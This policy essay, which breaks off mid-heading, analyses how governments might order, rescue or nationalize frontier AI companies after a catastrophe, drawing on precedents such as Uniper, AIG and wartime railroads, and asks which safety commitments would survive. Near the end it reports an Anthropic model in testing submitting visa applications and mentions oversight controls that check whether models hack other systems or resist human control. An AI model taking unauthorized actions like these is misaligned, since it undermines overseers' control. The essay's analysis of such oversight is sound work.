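Uniper was Germany's largest importer of Russian gas. When Russia cut its deliveries in the summer of 2022, Uniper still had to supply its customers at the prices it had promised, so it bought gas elsewhere for several times as much. It lost about €40 billion in nine months. More than a hundred local utilities bought gas from Uniper, and its failure could have bankrupted many of them just before winter.

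Germany rewrote its energy security law that year to make rescues like this easier. By December the state owned about 99% of Uniper. It had bought new shares at €1.70 each and paid about €500 million for the shares held by the main owner, the Finnish company Fortum. Fortum had spent about €7 billion on them. A new chief executive took over the following June. The European Commission approved the rescue on condition that Germany reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028.

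The British government let Rolls-Royce's expensive contract with Lockheed lapse, as it had little reason to protect Lockheed. Germany paid billions so that Uniper could honor its contracts, because it wanted to protect Uniper's customers. If Anthropic collapsed, the treatment of its suppliers might also depend on whether the US government wanted to protect them. It would probably care more about keeping Amazon and Google in business than about the lenders to a small neocloud.

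### Managers, exits and the choice of whom to rescue

In wartime the existing managers usually stayed because nobody else knew how to run the business. Officials removed them mainly for defying the government, as Avery did, or on suspicion of helping the enemy. In a rescue the chief executive was much more likely to go, since the firm had failed and the public wanted someone to blame. Most of the staff stayed in both cases. The head of an AI company might therefore be more likely to keep the job in a war if the company had plenty of cash going in than if the war left it needing a bailout.

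Most of the takeovers were temporary. American wartime laws often had an expiry date, the owners lobbied to get their property back, and the public soon tired of federal control. But these are mainly American cases, and other governments were less willing to give companies back. Britain controlled its railways during the Second World War, nationalized them in 1948 and didn't sell them until the 1990s. France confiscated Renault in 1945 because its owner had worked with the Germans, and the state kept a majority until 1996.

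Governments rescued firms that others couldn't do without. Rolls-Royce made engines for the air force, Uniper supplied gas, and AIG's failure might have brought down several banks. General Motors is a weaker example, because other companies could have made the cars, and the government was mostly worried about jobs. Public pressure could also force a rescue. In June 1971, four months after rescuing Rolls-Royce, the Heath government refused to save Upper Clyde Shipbuilders in Glasgow. The workers occupied the yards and kept building ships, and within a year the government gave in. An AI company has too few workers to apply that kind of pressure, so it would have to persuade officials that the army, the banks or the hospitals depended on its models.

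Nuclear weapons were the main exception. The Army built the first atomic bombs with the help of contractors such as Du Pont, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of the plants that produced bomb material. Congress let private companies build nuclear power stations from 1954, but the government has kept control of the weapons for 80 years. Contractors still run the weapons laboratories. The University of California, for example, operated Los Alamos for more than six decades.

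The railroads are a better comparison than the bomb program for most of what AI companies do, because AI companies have owners who would want their property back and millions of customers who would want the service. The government had owned the bomb program from the start and was its only possible customer, so nobody asked for it back. If officials came to see the most capable models as weapons, though, they might return the chatbots to their owners and keep those models, much as Congress opened nuclear power to private companies but kept nuclear weapons under government control.

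### How well do these cases fit an AI company?

Railroads and rubber plants were valuable mainly for their equipment, but an AI company depends much more on a few hundred people who can leave. The closest parallel is AIG. In March 2009, six months after the government rescued it, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses, mostly to keep staff in the unit that had caused its losses. The public was furious, and the House of Representatives passed a 90% tax on such bonuses, though it never became law. Some AI researchers earn more in a year than a whole department of civil servants. A government that owned their company would have to defend their pay to voters who might have just lost their homes, or lose the researchers.

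An AI company's equipment would also wear out sooner than the railroads' did. The government kept the railroads for 26 months, and most of the track was good for many more years. If AI chips last five years, 26 months would use up more than two-fifths of their life. A government that promised to return an AI company in its original condition would have to buy new chips, which might be impossible during a war over Taiwan.

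The railroads' payment formula would also work badly for an AI company. Anthropic has lost money on its operations since it was founded, so its average operating income over the past three years would probably be negative, even though investors value it at more than a trillion dollars. The Federal Control Act let the president agree to a different sum if the usual one was plainly unfair, and an AI company would surely ask for one.

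The largest difference between these cases and a future catastrophe is that most of these governments were rich and intact. In 1918 Congress could set aside $500 million to run the railroads, and in 2008 the Federal Reserve could produce $85 billion overnight. People trusted these governments to keep their promises because everyone expected them to go on collecting taxes. None had lost its capital city or most of its tax base, as the United States might in a nuclear war.

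Of these cases, Ukraine came closest to a general collapse. Its economy shrank by almost 30% in 2022, and it could keep paying its soldiers and pensioners largely because other countries sent money. It took over companies during the war and put off paying for them until afterward. A badly damaged United States would probably do the same, and it might not have rich allies to support it. None of these cases is much help in predicting what would happen in a general collapse, when nobody could guarantee a dividend or sell a stake back to investors.

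| Case | Trigger | Legal instrument | Who ran it | Payment to owners | How long, and how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Wartime congestion | Army spending law of 1916; Federal Control Act | Railroad executives under McAdoo | Average operating income of the previous three years | 26 months; returned in 1920 |
| US telephones and telegraphs | Fear of spies and strikes | Joint resolution of Congress, July 1918 | The companies' own managers, under the Post Office | For AT&T, its usual dividend and cover for losses | One year; returned in 1919 |
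| US coal mines | Strikes | Presidential orders | Each company's president | For Pewee, only the costs that the government had added | Weeks to about a year at a time |
| Montgomery Ward | Defiance of labor orders | War Labor Disputes Act; claimed presidential powers | Commerce Department, then the Army | Not settled in court | Under two weeks, then ten months; returned in 1945 |
| US synthetic rubber | Loss of natural rubber | Federal loans and ownership | Tire, oil and chemical companies | None needed, because the plants were new | About 13 years; sold in 1955 |
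| Motor Sich and four others | Russian invasion | Martial-law statute | New managers under state control | Put off until after martial law | No fixed end |
| Rolls-Royce | Engine development costs | Act of Parliament, 1971 | Its chairman at first, then new leaders | Part of their money, from the receivership | 16 years; sold in 1987 |
| AIG | Losses on mortgage debt | Federal Reserve emergency lending | New chief executive | None for the 79.9% stake | Four years; sold by 2012 |
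| General Motors | Collapse in car sales and credit | Bank rescue fund; Chapter 11 | New chief executive | None | Four years; sold by 2013 |
| Uniper | Loss of Russian gas | Energy security law | New chief executive from 2023 | €1.70 a share to Fortum | State must cut its stake to 25% plus one share by the end of 2028 |

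## Would a government choose orders, ownership or its own AGI project?

After a catastrophe, the US government would probably start by giving AI companies orders. A takeover would be much more likely if a company ran out of money and couldn't fill those orders. A state AGI project would take the longest to set up, and a badly damaged country might lack the chips, electricity or staff for one. Most forecasts of government control assume a rich, intact country competing with China, so they are more useful for understanding why officials would want control than for judging what they would still have the resources to do.

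### A government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would be in charge but might not own the companies, which could work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

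Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, and no government would leave such a powerful weapon to a private chief executive. He also thought governments tend to ignore a danger for a long time and then act within weeks. In early March 2020 many American officials were playing down Covid-19, and by the end of the month Congress had approved spending worth about a tenth of the country's annual output. The US government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for early research, and full-scale work didn't start until December 1941.

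In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technical forecasts were on track, but most of the political ones weren't. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act to start an AGI project. Since then, Anthropic has sold shares to the public and OpenAI has been preparing to, which makes a merger harder. But Aschenbrenner's deadline is still at least a year away.

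In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo program as a model because it drew on much more of society. The government has started a far more modest project, the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy announced in November 2025. It applies AI to science, energy and national security with partners such as Nvidia and Oracle.

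The government might be able to create its own AGI project without buying any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The AI companies would still exist, but they would have to work for the project or stop competing. This is a very ambitious reading of the Act, and a court might reject it in peacetime, but a president could plausibly try it after an attack.

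### More control without ownership

The main alternative forecast is soft nationalization, in which officials add controls one at a time as they grow more worried about AI, and take ownership only if everything else fails. They could station inspectors inside the labs, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. They could also require approval for large training runs, decide which customers may use a model, or put their own people on a company's board. These controls cost far less than buying a trillion-dollar company, and they preserve the competition that many officials credit for America's lead.

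Electricity is a precedent for leaving AI companies in private hands. The American military depends on it, yet private companies developed most of the industry and still supply most of the power. But spies could copy an AI model's files, so the government has more reason to guard AI than electricity.

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages. Officials first want to see what the labs are doing, through reports and tests. Then they want a say over training runs and releases. After that they bring the labs into government work, with classified models and priority access to chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. The article lists four events that could speed things up:

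- A model becomes dangerously good at hacking, biology, strategic planning or AI research.
- Officials learn about a major training run or release too late.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough, or another shock from abroad threatens the American lead.

Something like the first event has already happened. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking ability. The government briefly restricted a related model but didn't try to take over the company. The stages also came out of order, because the military was using Claude in classified systems before officials had much say over releases.

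The Pentagon's behavior is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it had come to rely on Claude but switched to other suppliers instead of taking control of Anthropic. A customer with several suppliers has little reason to own one, and Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's announcement that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider."

Other evidence supports soft nationalization. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reported that Trump had told defense contractors to stop buying back shares and to limit their chief executives' pay, even though the government did not own the companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further by mentioning "potential nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligence, but the Cairo Review treats this as contingency planning.

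None of the Cairo Review's four events involves an AI company running out of money. This is a serious omission because a company could face this after a catastrophe, and inspections and release rules would not help it pay for cloud computing.

### Proposals for public ownership

Schneier and Sanders argue that frontier models lose their value within months and that competitors give similar ones away. They think the labs may therefore never earn enough to satisfy investors, even though the public finds the models useful. If investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, they say, the government should take the companies over and run their research as public laboratories. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have much smaller public AI labs.

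Investors are still funding frontier AI companies. Three months after Schneier and Sanders made their proposal, Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing ever. OpenAI is closer to the situation they describe, but it still raised $11 billion.

Public labs would have a tight budget. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development. But OpenAI's plans imply spending about $145 billion in 2027, and Anthropic's computing alone will cost about $71 billion in the year to September 2027, which together exceed the whole federal research budget. Public labs would still earn some revenue and, under the proposal, would train fewer models. The proposal is therefore affordable mainly if the labs stop racing, which the Pentagon might not accept during a war.

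A government might also find it difficult to sell a failed AI company it had taken over. Contrary Research gives two American examples from the 1970s. The government created Conrail to take over bankrupt freight railroads and sold it in 1987. It created Amtrak to run passenger trains that private railroads didn't want, and although many people expected Amtrak to be temporary, the government still owns it. An AI lab that kept losing money would be more likely to remain government-owned, as Amtrak has.

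Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, whether or not it fails. Under the bill described in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares and could try to block decisions it considered harmful. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

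The senator's office expects a $7 trillion fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. If AI shares fell 80% after a catastrophe, the same 5% would come to about $200 each. The government wouldn't lose an investment, because it wouldn't have paid for the shares, but households that counted on the money would lose income. The plan also wouldn't save a company that was short of cash, because paying a tax in shares gives the company no money to spend.

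The senator introduced the bill in June with no other official sponsors, according to Fortune (2026). The White House hadn't said how large a stake it wanted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. There was no legal mechanism for the public stake, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

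A government is more likely to end up owning an AI company through a rescue than through a tax. jhallard describes a "bailout trap" in which the government guarantees the company's loans and computing contracts, then asks for board seats and more classified work in return. In this scenario, staff who can't get security clearances can no longer work closely with colleagues who have them. Development slows, customers leave, and the company needs more help, so the government could end up running it without ever deciding to.

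### Why orders are cheapest while a company is solvent

Suppose the Army wants $10 billion of AI services a year from a company like OpenAI. The company spends about $95 billion a year. In normal times, its investors and other customers cover most of that, so the Army can pay for only the computing it uses and still benefit from everything else the company has built.

Suppose a war cuts the company's other revenue by 80% and nobody will invest. The company would lose about $7.2 billion a month, and the Army's whole order would cover about six weeks of that. The order would still be legally binding, but that wouldn't help much if the cloud provider wanted payment in advance and the staff hadn't received their wages.

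The government could pay the company much more than the work is worth. It would probably be cheaper to let a richer firm absorb the company and give that firm the order. If the cloud companies were also in trouble, officials might have to choose between taking over the AI company and doing without its models.

If the government lent the company enough to keep working through bankruptcy, officials could continue to use orders without nationalizing it. But this would work much better if they started lending before the money ran out, because the best researchers might not stay through a bankruptcy.

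Acting early would be politically awkward, because OpenAI would hardly seem to need public money while it still had $100 billion, even if that money was due to run out within a year. Anthropic's larger reserves would give officials more time to rely on orders.

### What a state would need to run a frontier lab

#### Staff

A government can install new managers at an AI company quite easily, but they still need researchers. jhallard notes that many frontier researchers are on work visas, so officials could speed up renewals for those who cooperate. That might keep some researchers in the country, but it wouldn't make them work hard.

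Labs may come to depend less on their researchers. jhallard thinks a lab that depends on 200 hard-to-replace people can fall apart under pressure, whereas one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier for the government to control. Nobody knows how quickly labs will automate that much of their research. If they do it by 2030, a takeover then could be much more practical than one in 2026.

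Security requirements would make a state project harder to staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. A government that took this seriously would want to vet everyone before they joined, which could take months and exclude many foreign-born researchers.

After partial destruction, the government could offer researchers things that they might not be able to buy. The Manhattan Project built houses and a school at Los Alamos for its scientists' families. A researcher whose city had lost its water supply might join a state project for similar housing and schooling, even at civil-service pay.

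#### Chips and spare parts

A government that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would still need the cloud companies' chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The government's own computers are much too small for a national AGI project. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes the department's largest planned AI supercomputer, Solstice, which will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring together the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, by the end of 2027. Even if each Blackwell chip does the work of two or three H100s, Solstice would have only about 1% of that computing power.

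Berg and Ho's estimate depends on Nvidia continuing to deliver chips, and they warn that a war over Taiwan could prevent this. Without new chips, technicians could keep most of a data center running for several years by taking parts from broken machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about 8% would have failed in a year at that rate. A destroyed electrical transformer would be a more urgent problem, because manufacturers often need two years or more to deliver a large one.

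#### Electricity

Berg and Ho calculate that training a model on all those chips at one site would take 7.4 gigawatts, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They expect that a determined government would find the power in peacetime, partly by using the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. After partial destruction, hospitals, water plants and cold stores for food would need that power too, and officials seem very unlikely to put a training run ahead of them.

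Running an existing model takes much less power. A 100-megawatt data center could support a lot of military or repair work with less than 2% of New York's average supply. If transmission lines were down, a data center in Texas with its own gas turbines might also have electricity that couldn't reach any hospital, though officials could still decide that the gas was more useful elsewhere.

#### Money

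At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of national output and the Apollo program 0.8%. Berg and Ho put the modern equivalents at about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, far more than either. In normal times, a state project would therefore gain more from combining the companies' chips than from spending more. Berg and Ho think combining them would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

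A financial shock could change this. If private investment stopped, a government spending $244 billion a year might have the largest AI budget in the country. It could also hire staff and rent chips at lower prices. After partial destruction, the government would also have to pay to rebuild cities, and it might have trouble borrowing the money for AI.

### China has less need to seize its labs

The Chinese government can already influence private AI companies through party officials, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, state purchases and access to computing power. State-backed funds have also bought 1% stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba that came with a board seat. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that Beijing will steer its labs rather than seize them.

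Beijing also has reasons to leave the owners in place. Chinese labs need talented engineers, paying customers and contact with researchers abroad. If officials took over a lab and its best people left, the lab could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests that officials know this.

Beijing might go further if a lab became indispensable and then resisted instructions, if Chinese companies moved too much of their work to foreign data centers, or if there were an American breakthrough. Even then, the Cairo Review expects tighter licensing and more direct instructions before any formal takeover.

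A lack of cash would be less likely to force a takeover in China than in the United States, because China's largest banks belong to the state and officials could have them lend to a struggling lab. Chips would be harder to find than cash. China has around 11% of the world's AI computing, measured by power use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and a war over Taiwan would also cut off many of its supplies. Beijing would probably decide which labs got the remaining chips, and that would give it most of the control it wanted.

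If the American government seized an AI company, it would also strengthen the case in Beijing for tighter state control of AI companies. The Cairo Review says Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the American government will overrule a private lab's values when AI matters enough. A seizure might lead customers in other countries to switch to freely available Chinese models, which no American official can turn off.

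### What could Britain, France and the EU do?

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models. *Europe 2031* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing in 2031. European governments have strong legal powers but few frontier companies to use them on.

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million, and the investor Ian Hogarth has argued that the British government should have blocked the sale or helped DeepMind stay independent, according to nss magazine's *What is “AI nationalism”?*. Britain could occupy DeepMind's London offices today, but it would still need Google's chips and probably wouldn't get a complete set of its models.

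British ministers can requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, though their emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless they make new ones. Parliament can also act quickly. On a Saturday in April 2025, it met and passed a law letting the government direct British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe while the Chinese owner kept its shares. A similar law for data centers would let the government control the machines without buying them.

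France has Mistral, which builds its own models and is partly owned by the state investment bank Bpifrance. In 2025 the French government also agreed to pay up to €410 million for the supercomputer business of Atos, a technology company that had nearly collapsed under its debts. France uses Atos supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons, so it wanted to keep the business out of foreign ownership. It might well do the same with Mistral, which would cost much less to buy than OpenAI or Anthropic.

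The EU itself has weaker tools. During a chip shortage, its Chips Act lets the European Commission tell some factories that received public support to fill certain orders first. But those factories don't make the most advanced AI chips. Any large rescue would have to come mainly from national governments, and the Commission would check that it didn't distort competition.

A European government could also seize an American company's local data center. It would get the chips but not Amazon's or Google's engineers, and it might not be able to use the best models. It would probably run Mistral's models or freely available Chinese ones.

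Aschenbrenner hoped that allies would join an American project. He cited the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb. But Congress cut off most of that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A European government that sent its researchers to an American AGI project would therefore have good reason to ask for a copy of the model's weights.

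### Judging the outcomes

The table shows where a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might be two years after a catastrophe involving the United States. The entries are judgments, not measured probabilities. More than one outcome can occur, because companies may end up differently and an independent company can also work under government orders.

| Catastrophe | Outcome | Judgment | Main reason | What would overturn it |
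|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial shock | Survives independently | Likely for Anthropic, unlikely for OpenAI | Anthropic could last more than two years without new money, but OpenAI probably couldn't | Credit returns within months, or companies can't reach their cash |
| Financial shock | A richer firm absorbs it | Likely for OpenAI | Cloud companies have the chips, and a merger needs no new law | The cloud companies run short of money, or officials block the deal |
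| Financial shock | Works under government orders | Possible, and likely in a war | The government may want more capacity, but several willing suppliers reduce its need for orders | Ordinary contracts provide enough capacity |
| Financial shock | State ownership or project | Unlikely, except for minority stakes | Cheaper options remain, and a seizure would probably need a new law | Several AI companies and a large cloud provider fail together |
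| Financial shock | Frontier development stops | Unlikely, though it would slow | Existing chips and power stations still work | New chips stay unavailable for years |
| Partial destruction | Survives independently | Unlikely | Officials control access to power, whatever the company can pay | The damage is far from the data centers, and rationing ends quickly |
| Partial destruction | A richer firm absorbs it | Possible | Cloud companies could take over without moving the models | Courts and payment systems stay closed |
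| Partial destruction | Works under government orders | Likely | Officials already ration power and need the existing staff | The company can't pay its staff, and nobody pays it in advance |
| Partial destruction | State ownership or project | Possible | A company without money can't fill orders for long | Advance payments keep private companies working |
| Partial destruction | Frontier development stops | Possible for a year or more | Repairs and existing models need the power more | Leaders believe that an enemy is still training |
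| General collapse | Survives independently | Very unlikely | Customers, banks and courts have stopped working | Trade and money recover quickly in one region |
| General collapse | A richer firm absorbs it | Very unlikely | Hardly any firm could pay or enforce a sale | A large company keeps its own power, staff and supplies |
| General collapse | Works under government orders | Unlikely, except locally | National officials can't enforce them | A governor or general controls a working data center |
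| General collapse | State ownership or project | Very unlikely | The state needs its people and fuel for survival | A surviving government has ample power and food |
| General collapse | Frontier development stops | Likely | Training needs too many things that no longer work | A less damaged country continues |

The judgment about whether a government would choose orders or ownership after partial destruction is the least certain of these. It depends heavily on whether officials pay AI companies in advance during the first few weeks, which they might not do if the government is still working out how to pay its own soldiers.

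### Frontier development might simply stop

Some researchers want governments to stop frontier development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries first build ways to monitor powerful chips and then agree on a halt, which could last for decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if companies continue as they are.

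A catastrophe could stop development without any agreement. Companies might still run their existing models but have no money, electricity or new chips to train better ones. This halt would be much less reliable than the one Barnett and Scher want, because nobody would be monitoring the chips, and the first country to recover could start again from surviving copies of the weights.

A government that feared this might keep a small project going even while it rationed electricity, but it would also have to protect the project. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage. If the United States had moved its best researchers and chips to one site, as Aschenbrenner proposed, an enemy would have only one site to attack.

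## Which safety commitments would survive a rescue or a takeover?

Few safety commitments covering frontier AI companies would survive every kind of rescue or takeover. Duties in state and European law would still bind a lab that ran short of money, and often one that was sold, but the US government could escape most of them by running a lab itself. The companies' own promises are weaker because a company can rewrite them, and a buyer would not have made them.

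### Frameworks that the companies can rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how it protects against misuse, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

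Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. It now promises to delay models that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if its competitors have strong protections that it hasn't matched. It would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

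A catastrophe could trigger Anthropic's promise about a clear lead. If a war left Anthropic as the only company able to build such a model, it would have to wait until it could argue convincingly that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, though the Pentagon might want the model immediately. But if Chinese labs count as competitors, Anthropic might not have a significant lead, and the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has one.

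The board could also change the policy. It has to consult the trust but doesn't need its consent, and it can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to request a review, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The frequent changes show how quickly a company under pressure could lower its standards, though they aren't a sign of bad faith.

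OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, covers similar dangers, along with harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control, and Google can rewrite it too.

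### Duties built into the companies

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors also have a lot of discretion, and could cut safety research to keep the company alive while sincerely believing that this was best for humanity.

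The Long-Term Benefit Trust can resist by replacing most of Anthropic's directors. Four of its five seats are filled, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees include Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve when it rescued AIG, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. If Anthropic disbanded a safety team, they couldn't order it to bring the team back and could only elect directors who would.

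Others may be able to change the trust's powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an early version in which a large enough majority of stockholders could do so, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the stockholders didn't need the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the structure Anthropic adopted for its stock-market listing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

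The trust could become more powerful after an attack. The founders' controlling share is held by a company, and it disappears once that company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If a strike on San Francisco killed five founders, the trust would keep its board majority and, after those 90 days, would no longer face the founders' 50.1% vote.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board of the business. Under October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety questions. State officials can enforce these agreements, which makes them stronger than a company policy.

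Even with legal control, a board may not be able to protect safety commitments if staff and investors disagree with it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to fire Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A board that tried to protect safety research while the company was running out of money could face a similar revolt.

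### Contracts with evaluators and customers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't block their reports, though it can remove some narrow kinds of information. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups in November, and can also ask them to delay publication. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept such evaluators on its own but won't slow frontier model development unless the whole industry does.

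These arrangements depend on the company's cooperation. An inspector at a nuclear plant has legal authority to be there, but METR's staff would have to leave if Anthropic ended the agreement, unless its terms prevented that.

The companies also limit what customers may do with their models, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Normally only the company can enforce these limits, and it can waive them for a customer it badly needs.

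### Duties in law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They may not punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

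SB 53 lets a company decide most of what goes into its safety framework. The company can later weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, so changing its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically change its obligations to California.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

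The EU AI Act covers models that companies sell in Europe. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. At Anthropic's current revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

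### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into other systems.
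2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor without having been audited.

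Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. The companies' main reason to comply is probably to avoid trouble with the administration. The administration's AI task force took its first "action" in October after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. After a catastrophe, the same officials might press the companies for more computing power and stop asking about the audits.

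### If the money runs out but nobody takes over

A company could leave its safety policies unchanged and stop doing much of what they require. But firing the safety staff wouldn't save much. If OpenAI had 300 safety staff and each cost $1 million a year, cutting them all would save $300 million, or about 0.3% of its roughly $95 billion in yearly spending. Safety staff might still lose their jobs in general layoffs.

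Computing power for safety work would be more tempting to cut, because safety tests run on the same chips that could be serving customers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Although OpenAI wasn't short of money, it broke up the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

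Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to see that the policy gets enough resources, but the policy sets no minimum. Some planned work, such as research on protecting the weights from the best-equipped attackers, would be expensive. Anthropic could postpone that work, though it would have to explain a missed goal in its next Risk Report.

State law would still apply, because Anthropic and OpenAI would be far above its $500 million revenue threshold even after losing 80% of their revenue. But a $1 million fine might not deter a company close to bankruptcy. The company could also avoid most of its European duties by leaving the European market, and it would lose little revenue by doing so if its customers there had already stopped paying.

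New investors might cause more lasting damage than the cuts. If they offered $20 billion on condition that Anthropic weakened the trust, the founders and employees might agree in order to save their jobs.

### If a bankruptcy court sells the company

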